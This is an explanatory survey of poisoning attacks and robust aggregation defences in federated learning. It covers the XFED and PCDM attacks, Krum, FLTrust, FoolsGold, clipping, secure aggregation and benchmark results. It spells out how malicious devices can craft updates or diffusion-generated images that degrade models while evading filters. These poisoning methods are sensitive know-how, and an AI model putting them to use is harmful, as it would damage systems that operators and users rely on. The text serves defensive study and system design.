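Many attacks designed to get past robust aggregation need the malicious devices to share information. Coordinating thousands of hijacked phones takes a control server, which a firewall might detect and which can fail. Mouri and colleagues therefore designed XFED for malware that infects many devices but runs independently on each one. The malware can use the device's own data, its honestly trained model and the global models it has received, but it has no access to the aggregation rule or any other device's update.

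The malware first trains an honest model φ, then moves it a distance μ in a harmful direction. In the more effective version, it sends

φ − μ × φ / ‖φ‖

where ‖φ‖ is the length of φ as a vector. This pulls all the parameters towards zero. The infected devices do not need to agree on a direction, because they all start the round from the same global model. Their honest models are therefore similar, and so are the directions towards zero.

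The malware also has to choose μ without data on how much honest updates differ. It estimates this difference from how far the global model moved between past rounds, assuming the two become comparable as training stabilises. It takes the median change in each parameter and adds a margin based on how much the changes vary. Using medians keeps a few unusual rounds from distorting the estimate.

The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, in percentage points, when 20% of devices were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was about 95%. LIE and Min-Max are earlier attacks that make small changes to honest updates, and PoisonedFL is a 2025 successor to MPAF. The SignGuard defence filters out updates with an unusual direction or size.

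| Attack | What the attacker has | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | SignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | Updates from all compromised devices, and the aggregation rule | 85.2 | 21.3 | Not tested |
| Min-Max | Updates from all compromised devices | 17.7 | 13.6 | 25.2 |
| LIE | Updates from all compromised devices | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| MPAF | Fake devices | 84.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| PoisonedFL | Fake devices | 83.6 | 14.0 | 6.9 |
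| XFED | Each device's own data and model | 81.4 | 15.2 | 81.2 |

MPAF severely damages the global model under plain averaging but does little against SignGuard, as expected of an attack that sends very large updates. LIE does little damage under any of the three aggregation rules. XFED, however, does almost as much harm with SignGuard as with no defence. Fang's attack does more damage than XFED against the trimmed mean, but it has the advantage of knowing the aggregation rule.

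XFED largely failed against FLTrust, a defence in which the server uses a small set of trusted examples to judge the direction of each update. The loss was about 7 points. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the server can collect such examples, but warn that it works less well if the examples are unrepresentative.

The weakest part of the scenario is the assumed share of malicious devices. To reach 20% in a system with a million devices, attackers would have to infect 200,000. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware has spread widely before, and that XFED could defeat several defences with even 5% malicious devices. That would still be 50,000 devices, all of which would have to take part in training.

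### Poisoned data from a generator

Device attestation offers little protection against data poisoning. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a data poisoning attack that is harder to detect than label flipping. The attacker needs only the data on its own devices, and aims to degrade the global model's overall performance.

The attack uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. The attacker trains one on the device's own images, but adds a "poisoning vector", a pattern of noise that distorts the features of the generated images. The attacker also uses about 20 coarse steps instead of the usual thousand or so, which saves time and leaves the images vague. The generated images keep their correct labels and roughly resemble the originals. The device then trains on them in the normal way.

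An earlier attack, VagueGAN, also generated vague images but used a different kind of generator, whose outputs tend to be too similar. This made the updates from its malicious devices suspiciously alike. When Sun and colleagues plotted the updates in two dimensions, those from PCDM were spread out among those from honest devices.

The simulation had 100 devices, 20 of which trained in each round. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, under plain averaging when the data is IID and 30% of devices are malicious.

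| Images | No attack | Label flipping | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Clothing | 88.0 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 76.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 55.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

PCDM lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the easiest task and 18.4 on the hardest. VagueGAN was sometimes more damaging, for example on CIFAR-100 when the data were non-IID and 30% of devices were malicious. PCDM's main advantage is therefore that it is harder to detect.

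The attacker can trade stealth for damage and vice versa. A stronger poisoning vector lowers accuracy further, but it also moves the updates away from the honest ones. More training or more diffusion steps make the images more realistic, which hides the attack better but weakens it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to every defence they tested, but their results are more mixed. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, having 30% malicious devices lowered accuracy by 10.7 points under plain averaging, but by only 2.8 points under LASA, a recent rule that filters updates layer by layer.

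Even this lighter diffusion model needs a lot of computing power for a phone or sensor. Training it and generating 3,000 images took about three minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train the generator on a powerful server and send it to the malicious devices, which would only have to produce the images.

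## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee?

A robust aggregation rule replaces the server's average with a formula whose result a minority of false updates cannot shift arbitrarily far. Most rules use only the updates from the current round. Others also use the devices' past updates, or a small dataset that the server trusts.

Suppose six devices each propose a change to one parameter. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the honest average is 1.0. The sixth sends −50. The average of all six is −7.5, so the parameter moves far in the wrong direction.

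*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no fixed weights can prevent this unless the server already knows which device to give a weight of zero.

Below, m is the number of updates in a round, f is the number of those that are malicious, and d is the number of model parameters.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the m values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if m is even. In the example, the middle two are 0.9 and 1.0, so the result is 0.95, and it would still be 0.95 if the malicious device sent minus five million.

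The trimmed mean drops k values at each end before averaging. With k = 1, it drops −50 and 1.2 and also gives 0.95.

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest share of false values that can push its result arbitrarily far. For the plain average of m values it is 1/m, since one false value is enough. For the median it is one half, and for a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest values it is just above k/m.

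Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The trimmed mean, unlike the median, needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, because k must be at least f and setting k too high discards honest updates. Both rules need little computation, which grows in proportion to d × m for the median and d × m × log m for the trimmed mean.

### The geometric median

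The geometric median treats each update as a single point in a space with d dimensions. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

minimise ‖v − w₁‖ + ‖v − w₂‖ + … + ‖v − wₘ‖

The plain average minimises the sum of the squared distances to the updates, so an update far from the others pulls it very strongly. If the distances are not squared, every update pulls equally hard, however far away it is.

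No formula gives this point directly. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), which proposed the rule for federated learning, approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts from a guess v and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average:

new v = (β₁w₁ + … + βₘwₘ) / (β₁ + … + βₘ), where βᵢ = 1 / max(ε, ‖v − wᵢ‖)

Updates far from the current guess get little weight. The small number ε prevents division by zero when the guess lands on an update.

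The first guess is the plain average, −7.5, which is 42.5 from −50 and between 8.3 and 8.7 from the honest values. The false value therefore gets about a fifth of the weight of an honest one, and the guess moves to −0.96. The next two steps give 0.59 and 0.87. Any point between 0.9 and 1.0 is an exact answer, because with an even number of values on a line, every point between the middle two minimises the total distance to the values. *FedSECA* (2024) used three steps in its experiments.

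Each step costs about d × m, and the breakdown point is one half, as for the median.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Another approach is to pick one of the updates that the devices sent. Picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others can fail if two malicious devices collude. In the example, suppose a second malicious device joins and sends −7.5. Because the first one sent −50, the average of all seven values is exactly −7.5. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

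Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to avoid this by ignoring distant updates.

1. For each update, the server finds the m − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round.

With the original six values and f = 1, each score uses three neighbours. The scores are 0.06 for 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, 0.14 for 0.8 and 1.2, and about 7,772 for −50. Krum breaks the three-way tie for the lowest score by device number, so the result is 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how the devices are numbered.

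Krum requires 2f + 2 < m, so with 20 updates it tolerates eight malicious ones, while the median tolerates nine. Krum also compares every pair of updates, so its work grows with d × m². For 100 updates to the digit-recognition network with 199,210 parameters, d × m² is about 2 billion, compared with 20 million for d × m.

Krum uses a single update, which wastes the others. Multi-Krum repeats Krum's selection q times, removing the chosen update each time, and averages the q chosen updates. If the server receives m updates and expects f of them to be malicious, this requires m − q > 2f + 2, so a server that expects more attackers has to average fewer updates. With 100 updates, it can average up to 57 if it expects 20 to be malicious, but only 17 if it expects 40.

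Repeating the selection also multiplies the work by q. A quicker version scores the updates once, drops the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 1.0 in the example. The 2017 paper left open whether a version that scores only once is also provably robust.

A more serious limitation of the proof for Krum is that it assumes IID data and requires the true gradient to be large compared with the random error in one honest device's gradient. With 20 devices, four of them attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires it to be nearly ten times as large. Gradients shrink as the model approaches its best state, so the condition fails towards the end of training, when an attack does the most lasting harm. The proof therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the model's error is almost flat.

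### Limiting the size of each update

Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones. Here an update means the change from the current global model. The server multiplies each one by

min(1, S / ‖update‖)

where S is the greatest length it allows. With S = 1.2, the −50 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.63. This is further from 1.0 than the median, but much better than −7.5. The work is proportional to d × m.

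With clipping, the harm grows steadily with the share of malicious devices. If a tenth of the devices are malicious, they can move the average by up to 0.1 × S in any direction in every round, where S is the maximum length of a clipped update. Clipping has no breakdown point in the usual sense, because the average can never be longer than S.

A lower S limits this further, but the model performs worse, as in Cao and Gong's tests. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) combined clipping with random noise and found that settings strict enough to stop its backdoor also made the model much worse at its main task. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found clipping more promising against the backdoor attacks known at the time, but warned that an attacker could design the most harmful update that fits within the limit.

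Centred clipping measures each update from a guess v of the honest average, for example the result of the previous round:

result = v + average of (wᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖wᵢ − v‖)

If v is 1.0 and the limit τ is 0.2, the false value can lower the result only to 0.97. The rule's weakness is the choice of τ, which should depend on how much honest updates differ. The proof covers attacker shares up to 10%.

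### Comparing updates with trusted data

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains the global model on its own trusted examples in each round to produce a reference update g₀. It then gives each device's update gᵢ a trust score:

tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. The server rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀, then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending a large update, and an update that points away from the reference has no effect.

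With a single parameter, the direction is just the sign. If g₀ is positive, the −50 gets a trust score of zero and all the other values become equal to g₀. The example therefore does not show the main difficulty, which is that in a model with many parameters, an attacker can choose an update at, say, 60 degrees to the reference and still get a trust score of 0.5.

The method takes about d × m operations, plus one extra round of training on the server. It has no fixed limit on the attacker share because it does not rely on honest devices outnumbering the attackers. But if the operator's clean data came only from office districts, the method could give a low score to an honest update from the stadium's base station.

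*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that computes the weights from the entropy of each update on an evaluation dataset. It too depends on the server having suitable data.

### Penalising updates that are too similar

FoolsGold is a defence against Sybil attacks. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reasoned that devices working towards the same false goal send updates that resemble each other more than those of honest devices, which hold different data. FoolsGold therefore treats similar updates as suspicious, unlike distance-based rules such as Krum, which treat similarity as a sign of honesty.

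1. The server adds up all the updates that each device has sent so far.
2. It calculates the cosine between every pair of these totals and notes each device's highest value, vᵢ.
3. If device j has a higher maximum than device i, the server multiplies the similarity it holds against device i by vᵢ/vⱼ. This protects an honest device that happens to resemble an attacker.
4. Each device's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one device keeps full influence.
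5. It replaces each weight α with c × (ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5), where c is a setting, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose two fake devices have a similarity of 0.99, and an honest device has a similarity of 0.6 to one of them but little to any other device. Step 3 reduces the 0.6 to 0.36, giving the honest device a weight of 0.64. The fake devices get 0.01 each. With c = 1, step 5 raises the honest device's weight to 1 and lowers the fake devices' weights to 0.

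FoolsGold does not require the server to estimate the number of attackers, and adding more Sybils makes them easier to detect. But it detects attackers by the similarity of their updates, so it can miss a lone attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. They also point out that two Sybils can disguise themselves by adding the same random noise to one update and subtracting it from the other. The noise makes the updates look different but cancels when the server adds them together.

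FoolsGold compares every pair of devices, so its computation grows with d × m². The server also has to store a total for each device. FoolsGold can penalise honest devices that have nearly identical data, such as two base stations on the same street.

### Scoring past behaviour

A server can also weight devices by their record. In a simple version, it gives each update a score s between 0 and 1 and keeps a running reputation for the device:

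new r = β × r + (1 − β) × s

The reputation r is then the device's weight in the average. *PIRATE* (2019), a design for training over 5G networks, uses a credit score this way. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more recent scheme in which devices gain or lose credit according to how far their updates deviate from the rest.

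Keeping the record adds almost no overhead, but the server still needs another method to produce s, and the scheme has that method's faults. It also reacts slowly. With β = 0.9, a device with a perfect record that turns malicious keeps more than half its weight for six rounds, even if the server scores each of its false updates at zero. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) also points out that a device's earlier misbehaviour can keep affecting training after the device becomes honest again.

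The table compares the rules. Its computation figures leave out constant factors, and its limits on malicious devices apply to the updates in a single round.

| Rule | Work for the server | Malicious devices tolerated | What the server must know or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | d × m | Fewer than half | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | d × m × log m | Up to k, which must be below half | k |
| Geometric median | d × m per step | Fewer than half | Number of steps |
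| Krum | d × m² | 2f + 2 < m | f |
| Multi-Krum | q × d × m² | 2f + 2 < m − q | f and q |
| Norm clipping | d × m | No fixed limit; harm grows with the share | S |
| Centred clipping | d × m | Up to 10% proven | τ and a starting guess |
| FLTrust | d × m, plus training | No fixed limit | Clean, representative data |
| FoolsGold | d × m² | No fixed limit; weak against one attacker | Each device's past updates |
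| Past behaviour | Very little beyond the scoring | Depends on the scoring | Each device's record |

### False values that look normal

A value of −50 is easy to deal with. Suppose instead that two malicious devices join the five honest ones and both send 0.8, the same value as one of the honest devices. The seven values are now 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

The median falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and the trimmed mean with k = 2 and the geometric median also give 0.9. Krum does worse, giving 0.8, because the three identical values are each other's nearest neighbours and so get the lowest scores. The quicker version of Multi-Krum drops two honest values, 1.2 and either 1.0 or 1.1, and keeps both false ones. The plain average is 0.94, which is closer to the honest average than any of these results.

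The false values look normal, so any test of the values alone that removes them also risks removing the honest 0.8. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) call this a mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The attackers choose one honest device and copy it in every round, so the model learns too much from that device's data and too little from the other devices' data.

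Robust rules can fail when every device is honest. Suppose five base stations send an update of +1 and four send −1. The average is 0.11, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, so the model learns nothing from the four stations that sent −1. If the same stations are in the minority in every round, their kind of data may never influence the model.

### What it means for a rule to be robust

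Since no rule can recover the honest average exactly in every case, researchers define robustness by how large the error may be. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F robust against f malicious devices if

‖F(w₁, …, wₘ) − w̄‖² ≤ κ × V

Here w̄ is the average of the honest updates and V is their variance, the average squared distance from w̄. The server does not know which devices are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of m − f devices. A smaller κ means a better rule.

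In the example with two colluders, V is 0.02. The median's squared error is 0.01, half the variance, and Krum's is 0.04, twice the variance. If all the honest devices sent the same value, V would be zero and a robust rule would have to return exactly that value.

No rule can have a κ below f/(m − 2f). The trimmed mean comes close to this limit when there are few attackers. With one malicious device in 100, ignoring constant factors, κ is about 0.01 for the trimmed mean and about 1 for the median, the geometric median and Krum. Krum returns a single device's update, so its error is about as large as one device's deviation from the average, however few attackers there are.

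This measure can make large models look safer than they are, because V adds up the differences in all d parameters and may grow with d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) measures disagreement among honest devices along one direction at a time. By that measure, the median and the trimmed mean can have errors √d times the best achievable. Even for the small digit-recognition network, √d is about 450. The rules that avoid this factor take more computation.

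### Why honest devices must be in the majority

The limit f/(m − 2f) becomes infinite when half the devices are malicious. Suppose five of ten devices send 0 and the other five send 1. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no formula based on those numbers alone can always be right. FLTrust can avoid this problem only because the server has trusted data, and FoolsGold can avoid it only because it assumes that honest devices differ from one another more than attackers do.

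Honest devices must be the majority among those picked in each round, not just among all enrolled devices. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten devices at random, at least half of them will be malicious in about 3% of rounds. Over a thousand rounds, attackers would have about 30 chances to break the median. Picking more devices per round makes malicious majorities and ties much rarer, but takes more radio capacity.

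### The error that remains when honest data differ

Even with IID data, an attack leaves some error behind. Yin and colleagues studied m devices with n training examples each, of which a share α is malicious. For a standard class of learning problems, they proved that no method can reduce the error in the model below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(n × m)

The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data. With 100 devices, a 10% attacker share makes the first term as large as the second. Enrolling more devices shrinks only the second term if the attacker share stays the same. Giving each device more data shrinks both, because honest updates then agree more closely and malicious ones are harder to disguise.

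This remedy does not work for non-IID data, because collecting more measurements from the stadium's base station gives a more precise estimate of how it differs from the other stations but does not reduce the difference.

Suppose ten base stations take part and at most two are malicious. Eight send 0 and two send 1. The two that sent 1 might be attackers, in which case the honest average is 0. Or they might be honest stations beside stadiums, and two of the eight that sent 0 might be attackers. The honest stations would then have sent six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25.

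Again, the server receives the same numbers in both cases. If it outputs 0, it is off by 0.25 in the second case, and if it outputs 0.25, it is off by the same amount in the first. The best it can do is output 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in either case. This error grows in proportion to how much the honest stations' values differ, and would be zero if they all sent the same value.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this uncertainty limits the whole of training, whatever method the server uses. Let G² be a limit on the variance of the honest devices' gradients. In the worst case, the squared gradient at the final model, which would be zero if training had fully succeeded, is at least of the order of

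(f/m) × G²

Allouah and colleagues proved that a robust rule leaves a squared gradient of at most 4κG² + C/T after T rounds. Here κ grows with the attacker share, G measures the differences between honest devices, and C depends on the starting model. More rounds shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. Doubling the attacker share doubles the first term, and doubling the differences between honest devices quadruples it. The bound assumes that each device calculates its gradient from all its data in every round.

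Karimireddy and colleagues describe a case in which the model can reach its best state despite attackers, provided that the attacker share is small enough. If the model is so flexible that a single set of parameters fits every honest device's data, the honest gradients all shrink to zero together, and attackers stand out more and more as training goes on. The researchers expect most modern neural networks to be this flexible. Such a fit seems harder to achieve when forecasting network traffic, which is partly random, so no model can predict it perfectly.

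Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median are less reliable when honest updates are further apart, and that the available remedies only partly solve this problem.

### Groups, neighbours and momentum

Those remedies make honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule.

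In bucketing, the server randomly divides the updates into groups of size s, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. This reduces the variance of the honest values by a factor of s. But a single malicious device can corrupt its whole group's average, so the share of false values can also rise by a factor of s. If ten of 100 devices are malicious, groups of two leave at most 20% of the averages corrupted. Groups of five could leave half of them corrupted, which is enough to defeat any rule that relies on an honest majority. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend groups of two.

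The random division can also turn out badly in a particular round. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which avoids this by replacing each update with the average of the m − f updates closest to it, including itself. With the original six values, the five closest to each honest value are the honest ones, so all five become 1.0. The −50 becomes −9.24, and the median of the mixed values is 1.0 instead of 0.95.

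Mixing does not always help. With the two colluders who send 0.8, it improves Krum's result from 0.8 to 0.86 but worsens the median's from 0.9 to 0.86, because the false values are close to several honest ones and get mixed into them.

Mixing provably changes κ to at most 8f/(m − f) × (κ + 1). When attackers are rare, this brings the median, the geometric median and Krum close to the theoretical limit. But the factor 8f/(m − f) is below 1 only if fewer than one in nine devices is malicious. Otherwise the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement, and evidence of any benefit has to come from experiments. Mixing also compares every pair of updates, so it takes as much computation as Krum even when the rule that follows needs little.

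Momentum deals with a different source of disagreement. A device usually calculates its gradient from a small random sample of its data, so the result varies from round to round. With momentum, the device sends a running average instead:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current gradient

With β = 0.9, momentum averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Much of the random variation cancels out, which makes it harder for attackers to hide small changes made in the same direction every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) combined momentum with centred clipping, and *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* describes momentum as the leading approach.

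Momentum does not reduce the differences between devices' data, so it cannot lower the floor of (f/m) × G². It is also better suited to devices that take part in nearly every round, such as an operator's own equipment, because a phone that the server picks once a month would average gradients from models that are long out of date.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Nearly all these rules require the server to see each device's update, which secure aggregation hides. In a common design, every pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

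Suppose three devices hold 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The first and second agree on the secret number 7, the first and third on −3, and the second and third on 4. In each pair, the lower-numbered device adds the secret number and the other subtracts it.

- Device 1 sends 0.8 + 7 − 3 = 4.8.
- Device 2 sends 0.9 − 7 + 4 = −2.1.
- Device 3 sends 1.0 + 3 − 4 = 0.

The total is the true sum, 2.7, so the server can calculate the average, 0.9. But the median of the three numbers it received is 0, which is meaningless. The server cannot calculate distances or cosines either. A malicious device could replace its 1.0 with −50, and the server would see only that the total was wrong.

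Norm clipping is the easiest rule to adapt, since each device can clip its own update. A malicious device would skip this step, so each device also has to supply a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggested such proofs in 2019, but noted that making them efficient was still a research problem. Such proofs would also not stop a false update within the limit, such as the colluders' 0.8.

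Another option is to apply secure aggregation within groups, so that the server sees only group averages and can take their median. Larger groups give more privacy but are more likely to contain a malicious device. With 100 devices, ten of them malicious, about two-thirds of random groups of ten would contain at least one attacker, and the median would fail. With groups of two, only about a fifth would, but each device's update would be averaged with only one other.

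Cryptographers have also found ways to run the more complex rules on hidden updates. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) combines secure aggregation with filtering like Krum's by using coded computing, in which participants calculate with encoded pieces of the updates. Li, Cai and colleagues review several recent designs that split the work between two or three servers. In one, two servers jointly calculate the cosines between updates to identify malicious ones. Such a design protects the devices only if the servers do not combine their information. Other designs calculate directly on encrypted updates, and one of these compresses the updates first.

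Dang and colleagues note that secure aggregation, splitting computation between several parties, and computing on encrypted data can each increase the amount of communication or processing. On a radio link, the extra data take up resource blocks that the model updates also need.

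## How do the rules perform in tests without a radio link?

Even over a perfect connection, several well-known robust aggregation rules can be no better than plain averaging at protecting a model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *SoK* when they tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Wireless studies add noise, lost updates and scarce bandwidth, so their results are hard to interpret without such a baseline.

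### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Eight of the attacks in the benchmark aim to degrade the model's overall performance. The other seven falsify training data, mostly to plant backdoors. Zhang and colleagues used the handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with both IID and non-IID versions of each. Every device took part in every round, and devices either uploaded after every training step or trained for longer between uploads. The tests covered 2,040 combinations in all. The main tests appear to have used 24 malicious devices out of 50 for the digits and 4 out of 20 for the photographs.

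The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight degradation attacks, when devices upload after every step. DnC is a filter that discards the updates that stand out most along the direction of greatest variation.

| Rule | Digits, IID | Digits, non-IID | Photographs, IID | Photographs, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (average of all rules) | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
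| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Geometric median | 66.2 | 45.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| Norm clipping | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| Centred clipping | 73.2 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 52.1 | 26.4 | 41.1 | 24.2 |
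| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

The median works well on IID digits. On non-IID digits, it is only five points better than plain averaging, and the trimmed mean is seven points worse than plain averaging. FLTrust ranks first in every column, helped by clean server examples that came from the same distribution as the devices' data. When Mouri and colleagues made the server's sample of purchase records less representative, accuracy with FLTrust fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

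The very high attacker share in the digits test makes some rules look worse than they would in ordinary use. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < m, and the test falls just outside it because 24 attackers among 50 devices make the two sides equal. Bucketing is affected more because averaging updates in random pairs leaves an attacker in about 73% of the pairs. Even with 4 attackers among 20 devices, pairing can corrupt four of the ten averages, one more than Krum can tolerate. In a separate test on the digits, raising the attacker share from 10% to 48% cut accuracy by about 35 points with Krum but only about 1 point with FLTrust or DnC.

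A badly tuned attack makes defences look better than they are. LIE, which hides small changes among the honest updates, cut average accuracy on the digits from 95.1% to 57.6%. On the photographs it cut accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%, because the formula that sets its strength gave too small a value. Testing only against LIE on the photographs would therefore have made any new defence appear to work. Random noise lowered accuracy on the photographs to 50.3%, about the same as the much more elaborate Fang attack.

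The rules rank differently against backdoors. On the photographs, the attacks that falsify data succeeded 57.9% of the time under plain averaging, 54.5% under the median, 46.3% under FLTrust and 8.6% under Multi-Krum. An operator who chose a rule from the table above might therefore leave the model open to backdoors. Krum, the median and similar rules also took 15 to 53 times as long to compute as plain averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long.

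### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

In these tests, the attackers take part in every round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 devices, 1% to 10% of them malicious. The server picked ten devices at random each round. The simulations used six datasets, two each of images, text and tables.

Chen and colleagues ran each test under "ideal" and "practical" conditions. In the ideal tests, all devices are equally fast and reliable, and the data are IID in all but one dataset. In the practical tests, the data are non-IID, slower devices do less training, and some uploads fail. They implemented both kinds of attack but report results only for backdoors: six attacks on images and four on text and tables. The server used plain averaging and no defence.

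Under ideal conditions, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, success depended heavily on the data:

- On hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger stayed effective at every attacker share, while the other three did much worse.
- On purchase records, an attack that splits its trigger among several devices had a high success rate at one attacker share, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at the same point. An operator would probably notice that.
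- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often.

Adding more malicious devices did not always help the attacker. The attack's success rate also rose and fell between rounds, so measuring it only in the final round might capture a brief peak. Chen and colleagues therefore average the success rate over the last tenth of training and report normal accuracy alongside it.

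The study changes the data, the devices and the connections at once, so it does not show which of them weakened the attacks. It also leaves out many of the attacks' detailed settings, so a weak result might reflect poor tuning, as it did with LIE in the earlier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues argue that random selection makes sustained attacks very unlikely. An attacker who wanted at least four malicious devices in 99% of rounds would need to control about 70 of the 100 devices. This is a fair objection to studies that put a fixed number of attackers in every round. They also calculate that a single device has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in five consecutive rounds. But an attacker with ten devices needs only one of them to be selected each round, and the chance of that in five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

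Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, so testing without a defence is fairly close to practice.

### How many devices can an attacker control?

Researchers disagree most about the share of devices that attackers control. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that attackers in large deployments can send false updates from at most about 0.01% of devices, or falsify the data on 0.1%. Earlier researchers studying attacks that degrade a model's general performance typically assumed 20% to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, a 25% share would require attackers to control 250 million phones.

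Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. An attacker could buy that many for about $25 each and break their security, or rent or build a botnet. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working whenever the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much control could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably also take over the server.

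The tests with these small shares of malicious devices used photographs, purchase records and handwritten characters. They involved 1,000 to 34,000 devices, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them in each round. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of devices were malicious. Norm clipping needs the least computation of these defences and worked about as well as the others. Limiting how much data each device may contribute was also enough to stop most data poisoning.

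Shejwalkar and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that plain averaging is "highly robust". With 0.01% of devices sending false updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on the purchase records. For the handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its results section. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a company's product.

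The results for plain averaging also depend on the server picking few devices per round. With 50 devices per round and 0.01% of all devices malicious, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. One attacker is enough to ruin the model for that round. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may use up to 5,000 devices per round, which would put an attacker in about two rounds in five. They also measure damage by the best accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, which hides a collapse near the end. This is reasonable only if the server can recognise the best version and keep it.

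The main reply is that attackers can have far more devices than this. Mozaffari and colleagues priced fake devices at $1 each, and the MPAF attack needs only fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps fake accounts out, so their figures do not apply where anyone can enrol. They sensibly say that an operator who cannot keep fake accounts out should fix that before deploying federated learning.

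Mouri and colleagues reject the claim that plain averaging is enough, but they doubt that fake devices would get past a careful operator. They expect the malicious devices to be real ones infected with malware. XFED defeated five defences with 5% of devices malicious, while older attacks needed about 20% to defeat the same five. For an operator without trusted data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum as long as fewer than 20% of devices are malicious.

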